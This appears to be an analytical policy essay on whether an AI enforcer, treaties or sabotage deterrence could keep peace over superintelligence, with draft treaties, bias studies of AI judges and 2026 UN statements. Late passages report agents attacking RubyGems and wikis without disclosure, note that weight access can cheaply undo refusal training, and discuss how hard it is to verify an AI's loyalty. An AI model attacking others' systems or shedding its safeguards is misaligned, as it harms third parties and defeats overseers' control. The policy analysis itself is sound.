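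Another commenter independently thought of a narrower version called Guardian AI, originally meant only to prevent people from creating other powerful, self-improving AIs. The commenter would probably add self-replicating weapons, such as engineered viruses, but thinks the idea would be much more difficult to extend to general peacekeeping.

### Two draft treaties against superintelligence

Other researchers would leave enforcement to governments and ban superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a full draft of such an agreement in November 2025, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The institute's leaders argue that ASI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The agreement would also rule out a night watchman, at least until the parties were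 confident that they could build ASI safely.

The agreement would mainly limit computing. It would ban training an AI model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what it took to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025. Training runs that use between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s running at full rated speed would need about two years to reach the banned level.

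However, AI developers keep finding more efficient training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third every year. After three years at that rate, a training run could produce an equally capable model with 1/27 of the computing. They therefore want to ban research on better training methods too, although they think banning research is a bad idea for most technologies.

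An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would run the agreement. It could act only by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites or a finding that it had broken the rules. To partly offset this, each would keep monitoring the other with its own satellites and spies, and would receive everything the agreement's technical staff learned. The drafters say they divided power this way because no AI agreement would work without both countries. They concede that neither government is worried enough to sign yet.

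Enforcement starts with diplomacy and sanctions. But Article XII allows any party to take "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build ASI in violation of the agreement. The party could sabotage the project by hacking it, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. It would have to treat such action as a last resort, publish its reasons and the conditions for ending the action, and stop once the threat was gone. It could not annex territory or use the action to change a regime. Other parties would promise not to retaliate.

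A state would not need permission to do any of this. The Council would review the action afterwards, but the United States could block a finding against itself if it had carried out the attack. The draft bases this power on Article 51 of the UN Charter and argues that self-defence against ASI may have to be pre-emptive. This is close to Kellogg's position in 1928 that each state alone decides when to defend itself, although the draft limits the purpose and requires evidence.

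A party could withdraw with 12 months' notice by citing its supreme interests, as in the nuclear treaties. But before leaving, it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, and other states could still attack any project it started later. Leaving would therefore restore much less freedom than leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did. The drafters also mention a stronger option that they left out, in which American and Chinese officials would install switches that let either country permanently shut down the other's clusters, so that enforcement would require neither an army nor an AI.

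*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has nearly the same limits and the same Protective Actions, but a very different council. Its 15 members would be the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten countries elected by region. Most decisions would need only a majority, and nobody would have a veto. If all 15 voted, eight could send inspectors into China or the United States over its objection, though the inspected country would still have to approve the individual inspectors. Both drafts make inspections harder to start than the Chemical Weapons Convention does, since an inspection under that treaty goes ahead unless members vote to stop it.

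The two drafts also give smaller countries different power over amendments. Any party can block an amendment in the book's version, but in the version by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China could together amend the agreement for everyone.

### Treaty-following AI

An AI could also help uphold a treaty by refusing to break it. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that governments use AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that obey orders unless doing so would breach a designated treaty.

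Suppose a treaty bans AI agents from attacking other countries' power grids, and a defence ministry orders its agent to break into a rival's grid controls. Before acting, the agent would find the relevant article of the treaty and interpret it. If the text was unclear, the agent might consult the rulings of a tribunal set up under the treaty. It would then estimate how likely the order was to breach the treaty, refuse if the risk was above an agreed level, and perhaps suggest a lawful alternative. It could skip most of these steps for routine tasks.

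The proposal addresses the problem of agents that are loyal to a government but ignore the law. Such an agent might break a treaty on orders, or because it thought a breach would help its government. A human official might refuse, leak the plan to the press or worry about prosecution, but the agent would have less reason to do so. Other governments would find it hard to tell whether anyone had ordered the breach, and might assume that someone had. Treaty-following agents would let a government bind part of its own future conduct, which the rising state in Powell's model could not do.

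An agent like this could refuse orders, but it could not stop anyone else from carrying them out. A government that wanted to break the treaty could give the job to a person or to another AI, unless the treaty covered all of its agents and other countries could check them. Publishing the agents' instructions would help only if outsiders could verify that the agents in use were following them.

The agents would also need to be good at legal reasoning. According to *Treaty-Following AI*, researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the 2025 Jessup competition, a mock international court for law students. The judges gave them average to superior scores but found their legal analysis weak. In experiments by the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis, AI models correctly described the method for identifying customary international law but didn't use it when answering questions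 about that law. This is a serious problem for a treaty-following agent because other governments would rely partly on its explanations to judge whether it was interpreting the treaty fairly.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Governments that can't agree on any treaty can still threaten to wreck one another's AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war.

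They reason that a rival's attempt to build superintelligence threatens other states whether or not the rival keeps control of the system. It may be able to dominate everyone else if it keeps control, and the system endangers everyone if it doesn't. Other states therefore have a reason to sabotage the project, starting with covert interference in its training runs and escalating, if necessary, to missile strikes on its data centres. Because each state expects this response, none should dare to bid openly for dominance.

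Hendrycks and colleagues say MAIM already describes the situation of the leading AI powers. MAIM needs no treaty or AI enforcer, and each state decides for itself when a rival's project has become too dangerous. They do recommend precautions, such as telling rivals clearly how a confrontation would escalate, building data centres far from cities, and letting other countries see what happens inside the data centres.

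States have sabotaged weapons programmes before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) mentions Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear work and the American and Israeli cyberattack on Iran's. But mutual threats would keep the peace only if each side could see enough of the other's projects and disrupt them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that better security could make covert sabotage and cyberattacks impractical. Missile strikes would then be the only threat left, and a state would have to choose between starting a war and letting its rival continue. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites several replies that doubt the scheme more generally, including "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work" by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney.

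MAIM is also part of the outside option for governments that would prefer a treaty. A country confident that it could sabotage its rivals' projects and protect its own has less reason to accept either draft treaty or a night watchman. The Protective Actions in the draft treaties would turn similar threats into a conditional legal right.

Only the versions of the night watchman with forces of their own would let an AI compel a great power to obey:

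| Proposal | Main rules | Who decides on a breach | Who has the force | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night-watchman ASI | No invasions, mass killing or unapproved ASI, among other duties | The ASI, perhaps with a panel for unclear cases | The ASI | The major powers, by consensus |
| American and Chinese night watchmen | The same | Each system, for the countries it oversees | Both systems | Unsettled |
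| Night watchman without force | The same | The ASI | States | Any state that ignores it |
| US-Chinese agreement against ASI | Limits on training, chips and research | The two governments by consensus, or any party taking Protective Actions | States | Either government can block the Council, but neither can veto Protective Actions in advance |
| Fifteen-seat treaty against ASI | Nearly the same limits | A majority of the council, or any party taking Protective Actions | States | A majority of the council, after the event |
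| Treaty-following AI | Whichever treaty the state has designated | The agent, perhaps guided by a tribunal | Nobody; the agent only refuses | The state, if it can use other agents or people |
| Deterrence by sabotage | No bid for AI dominance | Each rival state | Each rival state | Nobody |

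## Whether an AI enforcer would remove the reasons to refuse

One commenter on *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* doubted that any major nation would give up "the right of invasion as a last resort". No state has that right under the UN Charter, but great powers have the ability to invade, and a strong enough enforcer would take that ability away. The commenter expected leaders to resist this even if they wanted protection from a rogue superintelligence.

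Another commenter pointed out that the possibility of war shapes negotiations today, so if nobody can start one, a great deal depends on what replaces it as the last resort. The commenter thought that on Earth, the fallback might be that everyone keeps what they now own, without war. Things that nobody owns yet, such as resources in space, have no obvious equivalent.

Without war, governments would probably rely more on economic pressure. China's limits on rare-earth exports in 2025, for example, helped it get a truce in its trade war with the United States. Russia would have much less leverage, since it has more than 40% of the world's nuclear warheads but only about 2% of the world economy. A ban on war would therefore weaken Russia relative to China and the United States, even if the enforcer treated all three the same.

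The night watchman would also prevent extortion, so it would have to decide which kinds of economic pressure were acceptable. The first commenter objected that most negotiating tactics are underhanded in some sense, because they use leverage over the other side.

Better AI doesn't remove these objections, because the more reliably an enforcer prevents war, the more a strong state loses by accepting it. But great powers also refuse because they distrust promises, judges and inspectors, and an AI might address that distrust better than people have.

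### Promises built into an AI

In the bargaining model, a rising state cannot credibly promise to stay moderate because it will later have a reason to break its word. A government might make such a promise credible by building it into AI systems that would refuse an order to attack.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could reassure its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest worry that a frightened rival might start a war to stop the United States from getting such AI.

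An ordinary promise would probably not be enough. Suppose an aggressive government would gain 1,000 from dominating its rivals and lose 50 in trust from breaking a public promise not to. It would make the promise, wait until it had the AI, and then break it. Spending 50 beforehand to look peaceful would reassure nobody, because the money is gone whatever the government does later. In Patell and Guest's model, a penalty makes an aggressive government keep its promise only if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from breaking it. Powerful AI could raise that gain and also shrink the penalty, since a dominant country might care less about what others think. The government's aims could also change, because new people take office or power changes the people already there.

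One suggestion is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how an AI system should behave. Developers then train the system to follow the document, for example by rewarding responses that people judge to fit it. An American system with such a clause should refuse to help conquer another country, even if the president asked.

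The United States has already pledged to respect sovereignty in the UN Charter and the Shanghai Communiqué, its 1972 statement with China. Patell and Guest think putting the principle in model specifications would be a useful signal even if American officials could easily bypass it. The government could strengthen the signal by making any change to the specification public, auditing any removal of the clause and restricting access to systems without it.

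Turning this signal into a guarantee would be much harder. Current training methods don't reliably make AI systems refuse what they are supposed to. Rivals would have to be confident that every American system they knew about had the clause, and that no secret systems lacked it. A system that refused to attack anyone could still help with research that led to a new weapon, which people could then use. And because AI systems help build their successors, each one would have to refuse to work on a successor that lacked the clause.

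A shared enforcer would avoid some of these problems because no single country would command it. But the night watchman is supposed to keep improving itself, so it too would have to pass its rules on to each new version. Patell and Guest warn that a method reliable enough to do this would make mistakes hard to correct, and that someone could use it to lock in much worse principles.

A third commenter on the night-watchman post guessed that states could already make very strong commitments, for instance by agreeing to use nuclear weapons against anyone who broke a promise, but don't because they don't know what they want to commit to. The nuclear example is unconvincing, since nobody would expect a nuclear strike over a minor breach, whereas an AI enforcer could respond in proportion. The commenter's explanation is more convincing, because a promise that a government can never take back is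 attractive only if the government knows what it will want in thirty years.

A rival may not need a guarantee, though. It might doubt that the United States will ever gain a decisive advantage or would use one to destroy other countries. Patell and Guest argue that a modest increase in the rival's confidence could then be enough to keep it from starting a war.

### A judge without a country

An AI judge would not be a citizen of any country, and no government could threaten its family or offer it a job. The third commenter suggested that a judge this hard to sway could work with vaguer rules, but then doubted that its independence would matter. States could usually have found people with little stake in their disputes, and powerful states rarely deferred to such people.

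Great powers have occasionally accepted outside judgments against them. In 1872 arbitrators in Geneva held Britain responsible for damage done by Confederate warships that British yards had built, and Britain paid the United States $15.5 million the following year. In 1904 a Russian fleet on its way to fight Japan fired on British fishing boats in the North Sea, apparently mistaking them for Japanese torpedo boats. The two governments asked five admirals from different countries to investigate, and Russia paid compensation after the admirals found the firing unjustified. But in both cases the loser only had to pay money it could easily afford, and didn't have to give up territory or stop fighting a war.

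An AI enforcer would improve on this record only if great powers refuse judges because they expect bias. The Soviet Union refused partly for that reason, since it expected to lose most votes. But a government that knows its legal case is weak has more to fear from an accurate judge than from one it might influence.

It is also unclear whether an AI would be impartial. The philosopher John Rawls proposed that people choose principles of justice without knowing who they would be in the resulting society. *Justice After Identity* (2026) suggests that a language model might approach impartiality in the opposite way, by absorbing the views of many different people. It also raises the possibility that the model merely averages the opinions in its training text and repeats the views of the institutions that dominate that text.

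Experiments so far give some support to this doubt. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) gave seven AI models descriptions of imaginary war crimes, acts of aggression and other violations, then swapped the names of the attacker and the victim. A fair judge should give the same analysis both times. Another AI model scored the difference between the two answers from 0 (equal treatment) to 15.

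All seven models were less even-handed about rivals such as Russia and Ukraine than about invented countries or pairs such as France and Germany, by 0.5 to 2.1 points. Of the 16 rival pairs, the models treated China and Taiwan most unevenly, with an average score of 5.3. Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba were especially uneven when a scenario involved China. One of them rejected the scenario's premise for only one of the two countries in 22% of the rival pairs.

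These scores overstate the bias somewhat, because models also gave different answers when only the opening sentence of a question changed. Swapping rival countries added about 1.2 points to that inconsistency. A fair lawyer might also treat China and Taiwan differently because Taiwan's status is disputed, but the overall pattern held when Abboud and colleagues left out such pairs. They tested only models that anyone can download, with step-by-step reasoning switched off or set low. The larger model was more even-handed in both model families they tested at two sizes, so a much more capable judge might be fairer.

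Measuring fairness on Taiwan's status is harder, because somebody has to decide which answers count as correct. Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan in Chinese and in English. DeepSeek Chat, a Chinese model, passed five in Chinese but only one in English, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 passed all ten in both. Ko is a member of Taiwan's legislature, and a model could pass only by acknowledging Taiwan's sovereignty. An official in Beijing could ask the same questions and mark the opposite answers correct. The differences between languages are more informative. Ko reports them in 15 of the 17 models, but that count is too high, because two of the 15 gave consistent results in both languages.

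AI may do better at ignoring things that should not affect a verdict. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected the AI. The human judges were more easily swayed by legally irrelevant factors, according to University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*. Posner nevertheless argued in a lecture that AI is unlikely to replace human judges soon, as the law school reports in *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

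Great powers have kept most cases about their wars out of court, so an AI judge that follows precedent closely would have little to follow. Their lawyers would therefore argue over how the AI reasons in new cases, which has been a weak point. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), three models took the qualifying exam for a Polish appeals board and averaged below 40% for substance. Current systems are much stronger, so these results show little about what a future enforcer could do.

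### An inspector that forgets

Erasing everything an AI inspector has learned except its report would address the old Soviet fear that inspection would give the Americans a list of targets. But human inspectors have already dealt with much of this problem. *The GPT Dilemma* (2024) notes that inspections under the INF Treaty worked partly because inspectors could learn enough to check compliance without seeming likely to expose other secrets. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) adds that Washington and Moscow let each other's inspectors stand close to sensitive missiles and warheads.

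An inspector that forgets what it sees would be more useful where the inspection requires seeing the secret itself. For example, somebody has to test a rival's AI to find out what it can do, and might learn how to copy it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that an AI system trusted by both sides could run the tests and report only the result, but they warn that this depends on favourable developments in AI.

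Each side would also have to trust the computer that runs the inspector, because whoever controlled it could cheat. The host would want proof that the inspector's memory was gone, and the other government would want proof that the host hadn't tampered with the inspector.

Erasing memories also works better for a monitor than for a full enforcer. A monitor can visit a laboratory, report that it found no banned weapons, and forget the rest. An enforcer that might have to disarm a country needs an up-to-date record of where that country's weapons are. Such a record amounts to a list of targets, and a government would be right to worry about it.

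### Who sets, interprets and changes the terms

Even if an AI could keep any promise, judge without bias and inspect without leaking secrets, governments would still have to agree on what it enforced. In the bargaining example, whether the stronger state did better under this enforcer than by going to war would depend on which split the enforcer froze.

The night-watchman post argues that a compromise should be possible because the American states reached one in 1787. They disagreed about the slave trade and whether states should have equal or proportional representation, but they wanted a union enough to settle both questions.

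The comparison is less encouraging than it looks. The Constitution barred Congress from banning the slave trade before 1808 and left slavery to the states, which went to war over it in 1861. The compromise on representation gave every state two senators, and under the Constitution no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. California now has the same number of senators as Wyoming, with more than 60 times as many people. The American states had also just fought a war on the same side, whereas the United States and China would be negotiating as rivals.

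No agreement can cover everything, so somebody has to interpret it. In 1967 the Security Council called on Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The French text can mean all the territories, while the English can be read as requiring withdrawal from only some, and governments have argued about the difference ever since. An AI couldn't find the agreed meaning in either version, because the drafters never agreed on one. If it instead predicted what a panel of people would have decided, the losing government couldn't check the prediction.

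Building the limits into weapons doesn't avoid this. Patell and Guest discuss "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to aggression. A country's own military might try to trick its shields into detecting an attack, while an enemy might try to hide a real one. In negotiations over what counts as an attack, each side would push for criteria it secretly knew how to fool. A weapon that switches off when it crosses a line on a map is easier to build and to negotiate, provided the two governments agree where the line is.

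If changing the night watchman's duties requires a consensus of the major powers, any of them can block changes to terms that favour it. A declining state would refuse the revisions that a rising one wanted. In the past, a state that found a treaty intolerable could leave it or fight. The night watchman would prevent the war and resist any change that the other powers hadn't approved. Governments would bargain much harder before signing, because a mistake in the original terms could last as long as the enforcer did.

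### Taiwan as a test

Taiwan is the obvious test case for any proposed enforcer, because China and Taiwan disagree about whether the ban on attacking other states applies between them.

In October 2025, police in the Chinese city of Chongqing began investigating Puma Shen, a Taiwanese legislator, for secession. Suppose China later sends police to Taiwan to arrest someone like him, as another commenter on the night-watchman post imagined. The enforcer must decide whether this is law enforcement or an invasion. If it stops the police, China will object that the enforcer has treated a Chinese province as a foreign country. If it lets them land, Taiwan will reject the decision, since the police might arrest its president next.

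The enforcer could try to avoid the question of status by banning armed officers from any territory that another government controls. This would protect Taiwan without calling it a state. But it would also have ruled out the American operation to arrest Venezuela's president, so Washington might reject the rule too.

A blockade is more complicated. In 1974 the UN General Assembly defined aggression to include blockading a state's ports or coasts, and specified that "state" did not depend on recognition. That seems to favour Taiwan. But China could use its coast guard instead of its navy, inspect only some ships, and say it was enforcing customs rules in its own waters. The United States called its 1962 blockade of Cuba a "quarantine" for similar reasons.

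The enforcer would have to decide quickly at what point inspections become a blockade. Taiwan generates more than 40% of its electricity from natural gas and stores less than two weeks' supply, so a panel that took a month to decide would in effect have ruled for China. Even if the enforcer protected only foreign ships, it would have to decide whose ports Taiwan's were, because a country can normally close its own ports. A rule that treated blockades as a use of force would also have barred the United States from blockading Iran in 2026.

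Taiwan could declare independence without using force. In 2010 the International Court of Justice advised that Kosovo's declaration of independence had not violated international law. But under China's Anti-Secession Law, Taiwan's secession is a reason to use force. The threat of war now helps deter Taiwan from declaring independence. An enforcer that reliably blocked a Chinese attack would remove that threat, so China would reject the enforcer.

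To prevent Taiwan from declaring independence, the enforcer would have to stop an elected government from changing its own constitution, which Taiwan would reject. It could instead withdraw its protection after a declaration, but then an international body would be enforcing China's condition for peace. Some American officials might accept this, since Washington says it opposes unilateral changes by either side, but many members of Congress would not.

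A more intelligent enforcer would not help much in any of these cases. Everyone would know where the police or the ships were and what Taiwan's government had declared, but they would disagree about what those facts meant.

The night-watchman proposal allows for an exception for Taiwan, which would need a rule on whether American and Japanese forces could come to Taiwan's defence. The enforcer would either hold those forces back while China invaded or permit the war between the United States and China that it was supposed to prevent.

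### Checking what the enforcer learned

Even a government that liked the rules would need to know that the AI would follow them, because engineers from rival states would have helped build it and might have trained it to favour their own side in a crisis.

Arms control inspectors have faced a simpler version of this problem. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked the same from outside, although the INF Treaty banned only the SS-20. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one. Inspectors could therefore tell them apart without opening the canister by measuring the neutrons coming through it, and any trained physicist could check the result.

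No instrument can detect whether an AI system is loyal. Researchers are trying to work out what neural networks have learned by examining their internal parts, but according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, these methods don't yet give conclusive evidence that all experts would accept. Governments could test the system's behaviour instead, but Scher and Thiergart write that the science of such evaluations is still young, so important properties may be impossible to verify even when both sides know they are testing the right system.

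It is easier to show that the AI in use is the same one both governments tested. Scher and Thiergart describe secure areas on chips that run only code both governments have approved, which could provide this evidence, but existing chips may not withstand a determined attack by a state. Cryptography offers another way to prove that a particular model produced a particular answer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites a method that needed 803 seconds per proof with a fairly small model, too long for an enforcer with only minutes to react to a missile launch. Proofs of this kind also still revealed the model's design, which developers often keep secret.

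Governments would also have to keep checking the AI. Patell and Guest note that someone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo its training to refuse certain requests.

A commenter on the night-watchman post argued that a well-behaved enforcer would probably also pick up values beyond its job, so the signatories could not trust it to be politically neutral. The commenter inferred this from research showing that training a model to behave badly in one narrow way, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated ways. The inference is speculative, but a government would struggle to rule it out. Scher and Thiergart think developers could probably make current systems follow a set of agreed principles after a few years of work. They warn that this may be extremely difficult for more capable future systems, and a night watchman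 would have to be one of those.

### What the 2026 incidents imply

In September 2026 three researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a public library of software for the programming language Ruby, in May. Willison (2026), a software developer, wrote in a blog post about the report that nobody had disclosed the attack. The week before that report, the same three researchers and a fourth author had described an attack by AI agents on disused wikis.

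These incidents show that a leading developer could deploy agents capable of attacking other people's systems without being able to prevent such attacks. They don't rule out a reliable enforcer, because these agents were not enforcers and the night-watchman proposal assumes that researchers will have largely solved alignment before anyone builds one.

An enforcer would have to meet a very high standard. In the earlier example, the stronger state needed the annual chance of failure to be below about 1.6%. Judging only by the enforcer's record, it would need about 186 years without a failure to be 95% confident of that, because 0.984^186 is about 0.05. The weaker state, which could tolerate 4.8%, would need about 61 years.

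Developers could test many copies of the system at once instead of waiting. But 186 copies running for a year count as 186 years of experience only if each copy fails independently, and copies of the same AI share the same flaws. A simulated war may also miss whatever would go wrong in a real one. Governments would therefore have to rely on evidence about how the system works, and experts can't yet agree on that kind of evidence.

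States would also need to hear about failures promptly. The public learned of the RubyGems attack from outsiders, about four months after it happened. A state that had given up part of its army could not accept that delay, and would want its own experts in the enforcer's data centres, with access to the enforcer's records. Its rivals would want the same access, and each state would worry that the others were using theirs to look for weaknesses.

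## The mandates that major states might accept

An enforcer would need the consent of the great powers, whose governments recently said publicly how much international control of AI they would accept. On 23 September 2026 France, which held the Security Council's presidency that month, convened ministers to discuss the most advanced AI models. It was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including the loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also spoke, and both asked for more international cooperation than the United States would consider.

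### What governments said

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Council that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control of superintelligence", repeating Trump's words to the General Assembly the day before. Kratsios accepted international dialogue as long as it did not "drift towards global governance", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. He wanted governments to develop their own expertise and cooperate mainly by sharing best practices, as Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports.

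One explanation, from the bargaining model, is that a state that expects to stay ahead loses by accepting a freeze, and Kratsios called the United States the leader in the field. But the United States was even further ahead in atomic weapons in 1946 and still offered to put them under international control. Truman's government made that offer after atomic bombs had destroyed two cities, whereas Trump's has seen no comparable destruction from AI.

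China's ambassador, Fu Cong, accused "certain major Powers" of seeking "digital hegemony" through monopoly, evidently meaning the United States. He called for a consensus-based system of global governance, with technical standards and emergency measures, according to CNews' *Китай попытался перехватить контроль над ИИ у США* (2026), a Russian report. If "consensus" means every member must agree, the system would protect China at least as well as its Security Council veto does. China is also behind in AI, so it would gain from rules that spread access to the technology. Fu may have been sincere, but China would give up little under his proposal.

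In July 2025 China proposed its own international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters tentatively in Shanghai. China presented it mainly as a way to coordinate rules and share AI with developing countries, and did not mention inspectors or penalties in the announcement.

According to the Chinese news report *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), Russia's representative told the Council that each state should decide its own controls on AI, and that any dialogue should be between governments and work by consensus. On this point Russia is close to the United States. France's foreign minister asked for common rules and a global mechanism within the UN. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, spoke mostly about what governments should require of companies, and promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

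Other countries went further. Finland and Norway led a joint declaration that AI should stay under "human direction, oversight and control". Twenty countries and the European Union backed it at first, including Germany, Canada, South Africa and Singapore, but the United States, China and India did not, according to The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* reports that more than 30 countries had joined by November. The signatories wanted to build on existing UN bodies and explore whether the world needs a new institution for AI. Even these governments, the keenest on international control, had not yet agreed to create one, let alone give it enforcement powers.

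### What the United States and China have agreed

The American government objects less to dealing with China directly. In September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel to discuss AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed superintelligence "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". (The Trump administration calls all advanced AI "superintelligence".) The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) is vaguer, with Xi asking that AI always remain under human control. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden had already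 agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers much more than that agreement, but it leaves open what counts as a major action and how either side would check compliance.

Taken literally, this agreement rules out the most ambitious AI enforcer. A night-watchman ASI that destroyed Russia's weapons to stop an invasion of Poland would be taking major military action on its own judgment. Fu had also told the Council that humans must always keep the final decision over military AI, according to etnet's *中國常駐聯合國代表傅聰：堅持AI發展與安全並重，不應政治化* (2026). As far as anyone knows, neither government was thinking about an international enforcer, and they could make an exception for one. Unless they did, the AI could detect a breach and recommend a response, but people would have to order it. That would slow the enforcer down and let governments pressure the people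 giving the orders.

The Shenzhen meetings also showed how little else the great powers would concede. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump repeated his country's opposition to global rules for AI. He, Xi and President Putin then held their first three-way meeting. The Russian state outlet Sputnik's *APEC Summit* (2026) reports that their joint declaration reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and added that the International Criminal Court must respect the limits of its authority. Despite their many disputes, the three leaders could agree on restraining an outside judge.

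### The talks on autonomous weapons

Since 2014, governments have been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva, meaning weapons that select and attack targets without further human orders. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a treaty. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted governments to finish a treaty by 2026.

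Russia has argued that the existing laws of war are enough, and the United States has also resisted a new treaty on autonomous weapons. In late 2025 both voted against a General Assembly resolution that encouraged progress towards one, while more than 150 countries voted for it. Britain has preferred guidance on how existing law applies. France and Germany have proposed banning weapons that operate entirely outside human control and regulating other autonomous weapons.

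China has said it supports a ban, but only on a narrow class of weapons. In a paper it submitted in 2022, it listed five features of an unacceptable autonomous weapon, including that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started. Few commanders would want a weapon like that, so China would give up very little. Austria was still pressing for an agreement on autonomous weapons at the UN in September 2026, according to Regroup Playbook.

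The great powers accepted a rule on ordinary wars but refused to let a judge apply it. Here, the United States and Russia have so far refused even the proposed rule, although the United States says it agrees with China on the principle behind it.

### Limits that would make an enforcer easier to accept

A serious accident might frighten these governments into negotiating anyway. Each would then try to limit what the enforcer could do to it.

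The obvious demand is a veto for the founders. A veto brought the great powers into the UN in 1945 and would probably bring them into an AI agreement too. But the founders would include the countries most able to build a dangerous system, and the veto would exempt them. The founders could reduce this problem by limiting the veto to the use of force. A founder could then block an attack on itself, but not an inspection or a finding of guilt.

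Governments could also confine the enforcer to one danger, such as unauthorised superintelligence. A great power could then still go to war over other things. In the bargaining example, the stronger state could still expect 60 from fighting, so it would have much less reason to refuse. In a similar spirit, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed to the Council narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). That ban would be easier than one on superintelligence, because the great powers have already renounced biological weapons but have not renounced superintelligence, which some of them badly want.

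A narrow mandate may also have to grow. The draft agreement between the United States and China would monitor any group of more than 16 advanced chips. But if training methods improve as fast as its drafters expect, after three years a single chip could do more than 16 could at the start. To keep the same protection, the enforcer would have to monitor individual chips, which people might own at home. A government that agreed to inspections of a few dozen data centres could reasonably say it had never agreed to the monitoring of individual chips.

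Alternatively, the enforcer could detect and report breaches but leave any response to governments. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that limits on developing advanced AI can be designed so that outsiders can verify and audit them. A monitor is much less frightening than an enforcer with weapons, and if states could see that their rivals were not building superintelligence, they would have less reason to attack first. But a state caught cheating would face only what other governments were willing to do. A monitor could also do harm by wrongly reporting that all is well, because other states might then become less vigilant.

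Some governments would demand exceptions for particular disputes, as China would for Taiwan. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the United States does not support Taiwan's independence, but that does not mean it would let China take the island by force. If China got its exception, Russia would ask for one covering the parts of Ukraine it claims, and the United States might want one for the Western Hemisphere. A written list would at least be clearer than Britain's 1928 exception for "certain regions", which it did not name. But the list would probably include the disputes most likely to start a great-power war, and the governments it left exposed would seek other protection. Taiwan had a secret nuclear weapons programme until the United States made it stop in 1988, and it might start another.

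If the United States and China could not trust a shared system, each could watch the other with its own. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact could work without trust if it had agreed warning signs and enforceable brakes. The drafters of the US-Chinese agreement considered one possible brake, a pair of switches that would let each country shut down the other's AI clusters. Neither country would need to persuade an international judge before using its switch. But each could also use its switch for unrelated purposes, such as winning concessions in a trade dispute, and other countries would have no switch.

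Finally, the founders could let the enforcer act only against non-members. This might persuade smaller countries to join, since membership would protect them. But the United States and China would both be members, so the enforcer would protect them from latecomers but not from each other. Other countries would see it as a cartel, with some justification. The founders also could not create a legal right to attack a country that had never signed, so they would still need the Security Council's approval or a valid claim of self-defence.

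### Can anyone leave a ban that must not lapse?

Most arms treaties let a party withdraw. A right to withdraw is more dangerous in a ban on superintelligence than in a limit on battleships, because if the ban lapses even once, somebody might build a system that nobody can control.

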